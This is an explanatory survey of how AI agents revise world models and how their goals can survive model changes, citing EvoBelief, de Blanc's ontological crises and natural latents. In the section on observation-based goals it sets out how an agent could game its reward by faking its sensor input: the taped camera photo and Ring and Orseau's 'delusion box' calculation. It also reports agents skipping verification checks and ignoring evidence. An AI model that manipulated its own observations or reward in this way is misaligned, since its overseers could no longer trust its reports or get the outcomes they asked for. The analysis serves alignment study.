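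Having past attempts in its context also led the agent to skip checks. It no longer had to look up how the apps worked, which saved time, but it increasingly submitted database answers without running a query first. When splitting a $119 electricity bill between four people, the agent with past attempts in its context asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. An agent also trained with reinforcement learning asked for the correct $29.75 and verified the requests. Across the four settings, adding reinforcement learning restored many of the checks while keeping most of the time savings. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not show that the checks caused the higher success rate.

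Interference also occurs in external memory, because old and new experiences compete for space in the context window. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, had an agent learn to put objects in places and then to put clean objects in places. An agent that stored complete records of its attempts succeeded on the second task 80.5% of the time if it started with an empty memory, but 71.0% if it still had records of the first. On cases that it could not solve without a memory, the old records lowered success by 26.1 percentage points. The old records probably led it to skip the cleaning. When the agent stored short general lessons instead, experience of the first task raised its success on the second from 65.5% to 72.0%. The two kinds of memory were then about equal on the second task, and complete records were clearly better only while the task stayed the same.

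External memory has practical advantages too. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents use external stores because people can inspect them, whereas knowledge in weights is hard to audit or delete. *Learning on the Job* (2026) adds that every change to the weights brings training costs, a risk of forgetting and a new round of safety evaluation, and that a memory built with one model can be used with another. But the database agent stopped checking its answers even though its weights hadn't changed. A developer who retests an agent only after weight updates would miss such a change, so large additions to the memory need testing as well.

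*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that lasting, general rules belong in the model's weights, because a note in an external store has no effect unless the agent retrieves it. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) supports combining fine-tuning with retrieval. Agents with fine-tuned weights alone often failed on tasks harder than those in training, while agents that had also learned to use retrieved experience generally did best.

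If a language model controlled the delivery robot, an external note would suit a fact such as "the mail room has moved to the third floor", because somebody can date, correct and delete the note. The robot should follow a rule such as "open doors slowly when somebody may be behind them" even if a search of its notes doesn't find it. Training could teach the model to follow that rule without looking it up, but later training on something else could weaken the behavior, so developers would have to test it again before approving each update. A fixed speed limit in the robot's safety filter would not depend on the notes or the training.

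## When should an agent replace its model instead of adjusting it?

Keeping the right experiences doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the door in the short corridor is open by day and locked at night, and the delivery robot makes half its trips at night. Its model has a single number for the chance that the door is open, which settles at 0.5 when the record covers both day and night. The model then predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 minutes for the short corridor, so the robot always uses the long one, which takes 5. If the model had a variable for the time of day, the robot would use the short corridor by day and the long one at night, for an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 minutes.

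The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the environment correctly. More data only make the robot more certain of the wrong answer. The typical error in its estimate of 0.5 is 0.05 after 100 trips and 0.005 after 10,000. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts 0.5 and the door is open half the time. An ensemble of five such models would produce almost identical predictions.

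The order of the results is a sign of trouble. If the robot makes ten trips by day and then ten by night, it finds ten open doors followed by ten locked ones. The one-number model gives this sequence a probability of about one in a million, but it gives every other sequence of 20 results the same probability. The low probability therefore counts against the model only if another model gives this sequence a higher one, and the robot has no other model to compare.

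### Hypotheses that were never on the list

The standard way to compare rival models is Bayes' rule, which the robot already uses to estimate whether the door is open. The rule can only rescale the probabilities of hypotheses the agent already has, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Bayesian learning as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling some of them out. Many of its guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment starts with a nonzero probability. A real agent can't meet this condition because it is part of its environment and therefore smaller. It has no room for even one complete model of the world, which would have to include a model of the agent itself.

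Even when no hypothesis on its list is true, an agent that gives a hypothesis an initial probability of 1/8 will never predict worse than that hypothesis by more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits in total, however many observations it makes. So the robot will predict about as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but that hypothesis may be poor. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, the agent's probabilities may be miscalibrated, it may misjudge hidden variables and causes, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

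The door can produce such a swing. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the door is open on 90% of trips or on 10%. It makes ten trips by day, when the door is open, and then ten by night, when it is locked, and a sensor reports the door's state on every trip. Each report of an open door multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 9, and each report of a locked one divides them by 9. By evening the odds are 3.5 billion to 1 that the door is usually open, and by morning they are even again. The robot drives up to a locked door on all ten night trips and averages about 6.2 minutes a trip over the day and night. It would average less if it learned nothing and always took the long corridor.

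An agent therefore needs some way to add hypotheses to its list. But it can't replace its model whenever it finds an error, since every model that fits inside an agent is wrong in some detail. Demski and Garrabrant note that a conflict between a coarse model and a finer one may result harmlessly from approximation or may mean that one of them needs revision. The robot could reasonably replace its model if the error changes its decisions and a model of another form would avoid the error.

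### What logic requires

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard logical theory of changing one's beliefs in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything they logically imply. When the agent withdraws a sentence p, the theory requires that:

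- the remaining set still includes everything it implies;
- it no longer includes p, unless p is a logical truth;
- it includes nothing new;
- nothing changes if the agent never believed p;
- withdrawing a logically equivalent sentence has the same effect;
- adding p back restores every belief the agent lost.

To accept a sentence that contradicts its beliefs, the agent first withdraws the opposite of that sentence and then adds the new one.

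Suppose the robot believes that the door is open by day and that it is now day, but finds the door locked. It has to give up at least one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. In the theory, the choice depends on a ranking of beliefs by how firmly the agent should hold them. Gärdenfors proposed giving up those with the least explanatory power first, so the agent usually keeps general laws and gives up single facts. The robot would then give up its belief that it is day and keep its rule about the door. That is reasonable the first time, but if it did so every time it found the door locked, it would never correct a mistaken rule.

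The final requirement, called Recovery, is the most disputed. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel. An agent can avoid this mistake by recording why it holds each belief.

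The theory also covers only how to revise beliefs to accommodate a new sentence, such as "the door is locked at night", not how an agent might come up with that sentence. Because the theory doesn't represent time, it can't distinguish a rule that was always wrong from one that has become outdated.

### Replan, adjust or revise

Chu and colleagues call an agent that revises its own model in response to evidence an "Evolver", the highest of their three levels of capability. An agent that finds one door locked needs only a new plan, but if it keeps finding doors unexpectedly locked for weeks, it needs a new parameter value. Revision is for systematic errors that neither change removes. Chu and colleagues attribute these errors to an epistemic gap, which means that none of the agent's explanations is right, rather than that the agent doesn't know which one is.

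Under one proposal, a revision must meet three conditions. First, the agent must trace the failure to a cause using evidence that somebody can replay, such as a log with a screenshot, an error code and the actions taken. A remark that the page probably didn't load is not enough. Second, the correction must last beyond the conversation, as a new rule or test would. Third, before the new model becomes the default, it must pass regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Developers should also try it on a small share of cases first and be able to return to the old version.

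Chu and colleagues consider corrections harder to validate than to think of. A correction for one failure can damage another component, the tests can resemble the training data too closely, and the evidence may be biased or planted. A new set of variables can also affect a goal that refers to the old ones. They find the clearest working examples in automated laboratories, where instruments give fast and definite feedback. Robots are harder because a failed grasp might come from the camera, the predicted dynamics or the motors.

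They also argue that revising the basic laws in a model will require symbols, such as equations or written rules, because changing a neural network's design has unpredictable effects on what it learns. This may be true of discovering new physics, but it seems too strong for ordinary revisions. An engineer could add the time as an input to the robot's network and retrain it. If the network receives camera images, it might learn to tell night from day by the windows, in which case ordinary training would be enough. Whether a problem calls for adjustment or revision depends on what the model can already represent.

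### The life of a rule

EvoBelief (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed account in these sources of how an agent can add and remove rules. A language model with fixed weights chooses actions, and a separate program keeps rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". The table applies EvoBelief's stages to a robot that uses three doors.

| Stage | What happens | The robot's rule |
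| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | An outcome contradicts the agent's prediction | Door A is locked on Monday night |
| Rival hypotheses | The program records several explanations | "Locked at night" and "locked on Mondays" |
| Experiment | The agent runs a test on which the rivals disagree | Door A is locked on Tuesday night too, so "Mondays" is wrong |
| Independent support | The rule holds on other occasions and for other objects | Doors B and C are locked on later nights |
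| Permission | The rule may change predictions and plans | The robot avoids all three doors at night |
| Narrowing | Counterexamples reduce the rule's scope | Door A now stays open at night, so the rule covers only B and C |
| Demotion | The remaining support is too weak, so the rule loses its permission but keeps its evidence | Door B stays open too |
| Retirement | Repeated counterexamples leave no support | Door C stays open as well |

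A rule normally needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects before it can guide plans. The event that suggested the rule is never enough on its own, and a success that the rule brought about does not count as new support.

Independent support matters because a language model can produce explanations so easily. Suppose the robot has made ten trips and found the door locked on three. It considers 1,000 irrelevant conditions, such as whether the lift was in use, each with a 50% chance of being true on any given trip. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them matches all ten results. A condition that fits by luck has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also matching the next ten trips.

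The agent may run a test only if the result could change its next action, no established rule answers the question, and the test fits within its action budget. The program fixes in advance which results would support or refute each rival. If the required condition does not occur or the outcome is unclear, the test counts neither for nor against any rival.

In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug. It had formed a rule about cooling from a piece of bread and confirmed it with a lettuce. The rule was that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The program therefore predicted that cooling the mug from across the kitchen would do nothing and sent the agent to the fridge, and the agent finished the task in ten decisions. Without learned rules, the same language model predicted that cooling would work from where the agent stood, and it had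 not finished when it reached the limit of 50 decisions.

### The hidden key switch

Wang and colleagues tested how EvoBelief handles outdated rules in a small grid world with two rooms, a locked door between them and a box to pick up in the far room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door's colour but never opens it. The blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes. After that, only the green key does, and the agent is not told about the change. The agent has 24 steps per episode.

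In the simplest version, the only difficulty is finding the right key. In a second, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In a third, the key unlocks the door, but the agent must then open it with empty hands. The table shows the share of episodes solved before and after the switch. All systems used Claude Haiku 4.5. WorldEvolver is a rival system from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

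| System | Key only | Door must be shut | Two-step door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learned rules | 48% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| WorldEvolver | 20% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 17% |
| EvoBelief | 83% → 78% | 62% → 95% | 78% → 82% |

EvoBelief often did better after the switch because the first 20 episodes include the time it needed to learn all the rules, while the switch changed only one of them. The first version is the fairer comparison, because the scores near zero exaggerate EvoBelief's advantage. Wang and colleagues designed the two versions with those scores to require a step that a language model doesn't expect.

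In one logged run, an experiment in episode 5 confirmed that using the door while holding the blue key opens it. This rule ignored the door's current state, and the agent refuted and retired it within three decisions. In episode 6, an experiment confirmed a better rule that applied only when the door was locked, which guided every plan up to episode 20. After the switch, this rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. Two failures in separate episodes were enough for the program to set aside the evidence from before the switch. The agent began solving episodes again in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed a rule for the green key in episode 26.

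Several controls help explain EvoBelief's success. On new layouts of the two harder versions, it solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the language model without learned rules. When Wang and colleagues also shuffled the names of the colours and rooms, it solved 80.8%, so it had not relied on familiar names. Without experiments, success on the original layouts fell from 79.2% to 0.4%. On the new layouts, an agent that learned rules and ran experiments but never carried out a plan based on the rules still solved 57.1%, compared with 69.6% for the full system. Much of the benefit therefore came from the experiments, which also served as exploration.

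The agent solved 68.3% of episodes without the requirement for independent support, almost the same as with it. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and point out that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect in this world. One observation is therefore nearly as good as two. The requirement should matter more in a noisy environment, but this experiment doesn't show that.

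Another of their tests suggests that noise is a serious obstacle. In a simulated reactor laboratory, the agent had to discover a formula linking a property of a crystal to the reactor's frequency. It completed 17 of 24 tasks, while the three other systems completed none. In five of the seven tasks it failed, the property was a radiation reading with random background noise, and the agent never confirmed a formula in those tasks.

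All these tests took place in text-based environments. Wang and colleagues say that random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts. They also wrote code for each environment to turn observations into facts that rules can refer to. EvoBelief can combine those facts in new ways, but if the code leaves out the time of day, it can't learn the rule about night from any experiment.

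### WorldEvolver and EvoSim

WorldEvolver also leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it starts using new rules sooner. It stores past transitions and shows the model those whose actions resemble the one under consideration. When a prediction fails, a language model writes a rule to explain the difference, and the rule can influence the next prediction. Each rule starts with a score of 1. The score rises by 1 divided by the number of stored rules when an observation supports the rule, and falls by the same amount when one contradicts it. The system stops using the rule when its score reaches zero. With 20 stored rules, this happens once contradictions outnumber confirmations by 20. With 100 rules, they must outnumber them by 100, so the system keeps a bad rule longer as the number of stored rules grows.

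In one set of household tasks, WorldEvolver raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 3.6% to 52.9%. Most of this gain came from the stored transitions, since the rules alone reached only 7.5%. A filter also hides low-confidence predictions. Yet the share of tasks solved rose only from 23.9% to 26.1%. With a stronger language model, success improved in two of four settings and fell in the other two. Zhang and colleagues explain that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct.

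EvoSim, a system for building scientific models (Song, Tao and colleagues, 2026), can change a battery model's equations as well as its parameter values. It turns each explanation for a measurement error into a separate candidate model and compares the candidates on the same measurements. If none meets the acceptance criteria, it keeps the old model.

One task was to predict when fast charging starts to deposit lithium metal on a battery's electrode, which can shorten the battery's life and make it unsafe. EvoSim began with a standard model that left out this process and added a reaction for it. It fitted the new model to 14 measured conditions and then, without further changes, predicted six others with an average error of 1.79 percentage points of charge. Song and colleagues also had EvoSim learn from its failed candidates. In 45 matched comparisons, this reduced the share of attempts with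 a badly built model or a wrong physical mechanism from 73.3% to 46.7%. *EvoSCM (2026)* describes a related system that revises the structure of causal models through experiments.

WorldEvolver can act on a false rule immediately. EvoSim is more careful but slower, and it didn't have to act while its model was in doubt because it tested its candidates on existing measurements from other researchers.

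### Do agents accept a refutation?

Language-model agents often fail to revise their beliefs when no separate program forces them to. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on tasks that ranged from running simulations to identifying unknown substances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in the runs' written records.

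| Pattern in the record | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all runs, including routine simulations in which an agent may never meet a result that contradicts its beliefs. But agents also ignored evidence in 60% of the runs that required them to form and test hypotheses, so routine tasks don't explain the whole problem. One of the tested models assigned the labels based on what the agents wrote, which may differ from what influenced their actions. All three tested models are also well behind those of late 2026.

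Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model can't repair these failures. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple designs, and neither kept an explicit record of hypotheses and evidence. EvoBelief's results suggest that software that controls when a rule may guide actions can make a large difference.

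*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a lighter remedy. An agent that only had to plan its work moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then to further hypotheses, without ever writing down a belief and updating it. The paper's protocol makes the agent link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence so that people can check the changes, but the agent still decides how much each result should count. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. They point out that an agent can produce many plausible analyses of the same data and present the favourable ones, so the missing evidence is often an experiment that nobody ran.

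### Two opposite errors

An agent can also fail by giving up its rules too easily. In a trial where it had to find out which nutrients make a seed grow, EvoBelief found the correct rule but retired it after seeing a patch of soil where nothing grew. Growth also needs a seed in the soil, and the agent could not see whether one was there. This was one of three faults that kept it from completing any of the six tasks. In the revised version, the absence of a plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. That version postponed judgment on 35 such observations and completed 19 of 24 new tasks.

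Chance effects make this error more dangerous. Suppose the robot has the rule "if somebody is behind the door and I push it, the door hits them", but the door hits them only three times in ten. A program that requires the same result every time would treat the other seven as counterexamples and soon retire the rule. Even if the danger hasn't changed, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that the door misses the person behind it five times in a row. The rule should include a probability, and the agent should drop it only when the results are very unlikely under that probability.

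How much evidence a change needs should also depend on what happens if the change is wrong. A mistaken rule that the door is locked on Tuesdays adds three minutes to each of the robot's trips, so the robot can adopt or drop such a rule on weak evidence. It could start opening a door slowly after a single near miss, but should need far more evidence to go back to opening it at normal speed. This will gradually make the robot too cautious unless somebody reviews the old precautions. Detecting that something has changed doesn't show which new model is right, so for less urgent changes the robot can run the new model alongside the old one for a while without acting on the new model's predictions.

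Experiments can settle many of these questions, and some risk little. If the robot tries the short corridor at night and the door is locked, it loses five minutes. If it finds that the door is now open every night, it saves three minutes on each night trip. With 100 such trips ahead, the attempt is worthwhile even if the chance of an open door is only 2%. But other experiments can't be undone. An agent that manages a company's files may not know whether a clean-up command also deletes the backups, and running the command to find out might destroy them.

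EvoBelief requires an experiment to be useful and feasible, but not reversible. That was harmless in a game that restarts after every episode. For real settings, Wang and colleagues suggest human approval or explicit limits on risk. The file-managing agent could also read the command's documentation or try the command on a copy of the files.

Sometimes an agent can learn enough without experimenting. In the household tasks, EvoBelief used only evidence from its ordinary work, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it solved 66.4%, compared with 42.5% without learned rules. In the two harder key-switch puzzles, however, the crucial rules never gained independent support without experiments. In one episode, an agent without learned rules found the blue key and opened the door but couldn't lift the box because it never shut the door again.

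## What happens to an agent's goals when its model changes?

In the tests of EvoBelief, the goal stayed the same however often the rules changed, because a fixed program decided what counted as a box or a door. But if a revision changes the model's variables, a goal that refers to an old variable can lose its meaning.

Suppose the delivery robot's model has a yes-or-no variable for a person behind the door. Its goal is to minimise delivery time plus a penalty of 100 minutes for hitting that person. When somebody is there, the expected total for the short corridor is 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 32 minutes, so the robot takes the long one. Engineers then install a better model, which predicts which parts of the space behind the door are occupied but has no variable called "person". If the software treats a missing variable as "no", it stops applying the penalty, and the expected total for the short corridor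 falls back to 2 minutes. The robot then takes the short corridor and pushes the door into somebody, even though its new model predicts that person's position more accurately than the old one did.

Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considered agents with a utility function, which gives each state in the agent's model a number for how desirable it is. An agent that replaces its model faces an ontological crisis if the function doesn't apply to the new states, and it can't plan until the crisis is resolved.

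In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a model based on quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and the model may not include them at all. Never changing the model would avoid this problem, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. Designers also can't write a new goal by hand unless they understand the new model, which they may not if the agent learned it.

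Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of different difficulty. A new model may describe the same things in finer detail, as subatomic physics does with atoms. It may keep the same detail but place things in a new context, as when an agent learns that pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A goal may also turn out to refer to nothing, as when the goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Translating that goal would be a mistake, and the agent should probably ask what to do instead.

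### A corridor with an extra position

De Blanc proposed translating a goal by matching the structure of the old and new models. His test case is an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

The method looks for two maps. F gives each new position a probability of corresponding to each old one, and B does the same in the other direction. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps. To use the old model in place of the new one, the agent translates its new position into old positions, predicts the result of a move with the old model, and translates the answer back. If T stands for a model's table of transition probabilities for one action, the maps should satisfy

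B × T_old × F ≈ T_new and F × T_new × B ≈ T_old.

The two models should also predict the same observations. A program measured the total mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and improved randomly chosen maps by small steps. It got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this F:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
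| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end position in the new model matches the same end in the old one, and the new middle position is about equally likely to match either of the old middle positions. The utility of a new position is the average utility of the old positions it maps to. The old goal assigned a utility of 1 to position 4 and 0 to the rest, so the new goal assigns 1 to position 5 and 0 to the rest. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as its designers would want.

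This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at an end. The match is much worse in the middle. If the agent moves right from new position 3, it certainly arrives at 4. The old model, used through the two maps, assigns a probability of only 0.36 to that result and 0.50 to arriving at the right end.

A goal in the middle would also be ambiguous. Old position 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different places, new positions 3 and 4. The map gives new position 3 a utility of 0.496 and new position 4 a utility of 1, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. If the designer had meant two steps from the left, this would be the wrong place, and nothing in either model could reveal the mistake, because matching structures preserves a goal only as far as the structure determines what the designer meant.

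De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it covers only models with finitely many states and would take too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He suggests that programmers might translate the goal into a family of possible models before switching the agent on. This would avoid a crisis later, but the programmers would have to anticipate those models.

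### Goals about observations

A designer can avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, because changing the model doesn't change the sensors. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the reward signal it receives. De Blanc objects that the reward is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the environment, and that the agent may manipulate this proxy. If the delivery robot is rewarded when its camera shows a parcel in the mail room, it would get the same reward for taping a photograph of that scene over the lens as for delivering the parcel.

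Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes a more formal argument by Ring and Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes. Suppose the agent gives the box a probability p of existing. If it tries to use the box, it expects an average reward of at least p, because the box delivers the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't, it gets an average of r, which is less than 1, when the box exists, and at most 1 when it doesn't. Its expected reward is then at most rp + 1 − p. Using the box is better whenever

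p > 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.9, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 0.91, and exploring can raise p as close to 1 as needed. Ring and Orseau make related arguments for agents that try to reach an observed goal or to predict their next observation. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard argues that the agent should compute its utility from its model's estimate of the environment's state. He uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their actual well-being rather than what he currently sees. Watching a film changes his observations without changing what he believes about the dogs.

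The agent's utility is an average over the possible hidden states of its model, weighted by their probabilities:

utility = Σ P(hidden state | history, model) × value of that hidden state.

The history includes the robot's actions as well as its observations, so the model can learn that taping a photograph over the lens changes the camera image but not the parcel. The robot would therefore expect no benefit from the photograph.

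In one of Hibbard's two examples, an agent can observe a switch that is randomly reset to on or off every four steps. The agent earns 1 if its last action matched the switch and 0 otherwise. If it watches the switch, it can predict the position on three steps out of four and guess correctly half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it prefers to watch. This preference depends on the environment being partly random. If the environment were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by feeding itself false observations. The two examples do not prove that agents of this kind never deceive themselves.

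The agent has no model when its designers write its goal, so the goal can't refer to the model's variables. Hibbard divides the agent's life into two phases. In the training phase, a temporary utility function rewards it for learning how the environment works. Once its predictions are accurate enough, the mature phase begins, and the agent looks in its model for structures that match the designers' specifications. A specification might be a name, a description or a set of photographs. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the agent would need to find structures in its model that correspond to John Smith and to health. Most agents should continue to learn in the mature phase, and the match may change when the model does.

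If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Several structures may also match. Hibbard leaves the matching procedure to other research because he thinks designers of agents for the physical world know enough about that world to write usable specifications. The proposal therefore gives the agent a reason to find its goal again after every revision, but it doesn't explain how to find the right match. A wrong match is probably more dangerous than none. A robot that finds no match for "person" in its new model can stop and call an engineer, but one that matches the photographs to the coats hanging in the corridor will keep working and protect the coats instead of people.

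Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to change its utility function, because the change would score badly under its current one. This proof gives little protection against an ontological crisis. The agent that protects coats still has the same goal specification, and only the model in which it looks for a match has changed.

### Concepts that another model must contain

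It would help to know in advance which concepts will still have a counterpart in a later model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind for two agents whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world but use different concepts. The two agents could also be one robot before and after its model is revised.

Suppose the robot's building has ten doors on each of two floors. On public holidays every door is locked. On other days each door is open with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. "Holiday" is then what they call a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

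- Mediation: once the robot knows whether it is a holiday, the doors on one floor tell it nothing more about the doors on the other.
- Redundancy: either floor alone is enough to work out whether it is a holiday. The chance that all ten doors on a floor are locked on an ordinary day is one in 10 billion.

Suppose any other model predicts the doors equally well, and its own concepts fully explain the connection between the floors. By the theorem, the answer to "is it a holiday?" can be calculated from those concepts, whatever they are. The proof uses the fact that all the information the two floors share must pass through the second model's concepts, and that information includes whether it is a holiday.

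The theorem also holds in reverse, so only natural latents are certain to have a counterpart in every model whose concept explains everything the two floors share. One such model could use the complete list of ground-floor doors as its concept, since that list trivially explains everything the floors share. A concept that is certain to have a counterpart in every such model must therefore be recoverable from the ground floor alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be recoverable from the first floor alone.

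Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as an example. Measuring any sizeable portion of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and distant portions are otherwise almost independent. This offers some hope for de Blanc's agent, whose quantum model should still contain the temperature in some form. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), a critique of this line of research, repeats an objection from philosophers that temperature is the average kinetic energy of the particles in an ideal gas but something different in solids or radiation. The theorem would still apply to each system separately, but an agent that had translated its goal correctly for a gas might apply the wrong formula to a solid.

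The guarantee is also limited to matters on which the two models agree, whereas agents usually change models because the old one predicted badly. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the two models disagree about how many steps it takes to get from one end to the other. The theorem shows only that a translation exists and does not supply it.

The robot's most important concept may not qualify either. If somebody walks through a door and stands silently behind it, the earlier camera image is evidence that they are there, but the microphone picks up nothing. The robot can't work out from each source separately whether somebody is there, so their presence fails the redundancy condition. A later model may still represent that person, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

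### How much approximation is tolerable?

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In the general form of the theorem, one concept has to meet the redundancy condition and the other the mediation condition. The uncertainty that remains about the first concept, for somebody who knows the second, is then at most

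mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

In the paper's worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The majority side is usually the same both times, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The mediation error is zero because the tosses are independent once the bias is known. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

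That is a good result for a coin but could be useless for a rare danger. If somebody is behind the door on 2% of trips, the total uncertainty about whether anyone is there is only 0.14 bits, so a guarantee that at most 0.12 bits remain would allow the new model to contain almost no information about the person. For rare events, the conditions have to hold much more exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved a related theorem, that whenever a concept with some randomness of its own roughly meets the conditions, there is also one without randomness whose error is at most nine times as large. Other researchers found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* presented a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by the program Lean, with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. Readers of the post then used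 AI systems to reduce the factor to 96. For an initial error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 gives a bound of 1.77 bits, which is more than the answer to any yes-or-no question contains, while a factor of 96 gives a bound of 0.096 bits. Lorell expects the true factor to be between about 2 and 5.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to models with many smaller concepts, each of which affects only some of the observations. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that agreement about a single natural latent is a special case. In the exact version of the theory, two models agree on a concept only when it is combined with the more general concepts above it. For example, they might agree on "holiday and which floor is closed" but divide that information differently between two variables.

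### Do neural networks have such concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell tested no neural networks, but they point to indirect evidence, such as the many human concepts researchers have found inside networks and the success of merging separately trained networks. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives examples from language models, whose internal activity reflects the structure of numbers, days of the week and months of the year. Such findings show that a network represents something people recognise, but they don't show that the concept meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the flawed proof, also suggests a test that doesn't depend on the proof. Researchers could search a dataset for three variables, each of which accounts for the whole connection between the other two. At the end of 2025,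 Wentworth's *The Plan* still described the question of how networks represent their environment as "wide open".

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero) proves a theorem that comes closer to real networks. LeJEPA is a training method that keeps the features of related observations close together and pushes the features as a whole towards a normal distribution. The theorem shows that, in a class of environments with steady random changes, LeJEPA recovers the environment's true hidden variables, up to a simple linear conversion. Two networks trained this way on the same environment would therefore differ only by such a conversion, which an engineer could use to carry a goal from one to the other. But the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are normally distributed, which a variable such as "open or locked" is not.

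Networks may also resemble one another for reasons that won't last. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that today's networks learn from data that people selected and recorded with human instruments, so their agreement may reflect the shared data more than the structure of the world. Different image networks all learn to detect edges, which is close to the best solution for any of them, but there is much less evidence of this for concepts such as "dog" or "tree". Agreement based on human data could be enough for an assistant that works among people, but it would be less reassuring for an agent that builds its later models from its own experiments.

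### Does the problem arise in present systems?

Few current AI systems have a goal written as a function over named states. Pärnpuu judged in 2016 that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers could step in whenever a system's representation changed. Language-model agents now revise their own notes and rules between conversations, but their developers still decide when to train a new network. *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment* expresses doubt that the word "ontology" usefully describes anything in artificial minds.

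The problem can also arise when a model has no clear list of concepts. A learned policy depends on the model's codes, and the frozen policy in Nijjer's grid worlds failed when those codes changed. The reward head in a Dreamer agent takes the same kind of codes as input, so it could start predicting reward for the wrong situations if the rest of the model changed while the head stayed the same.

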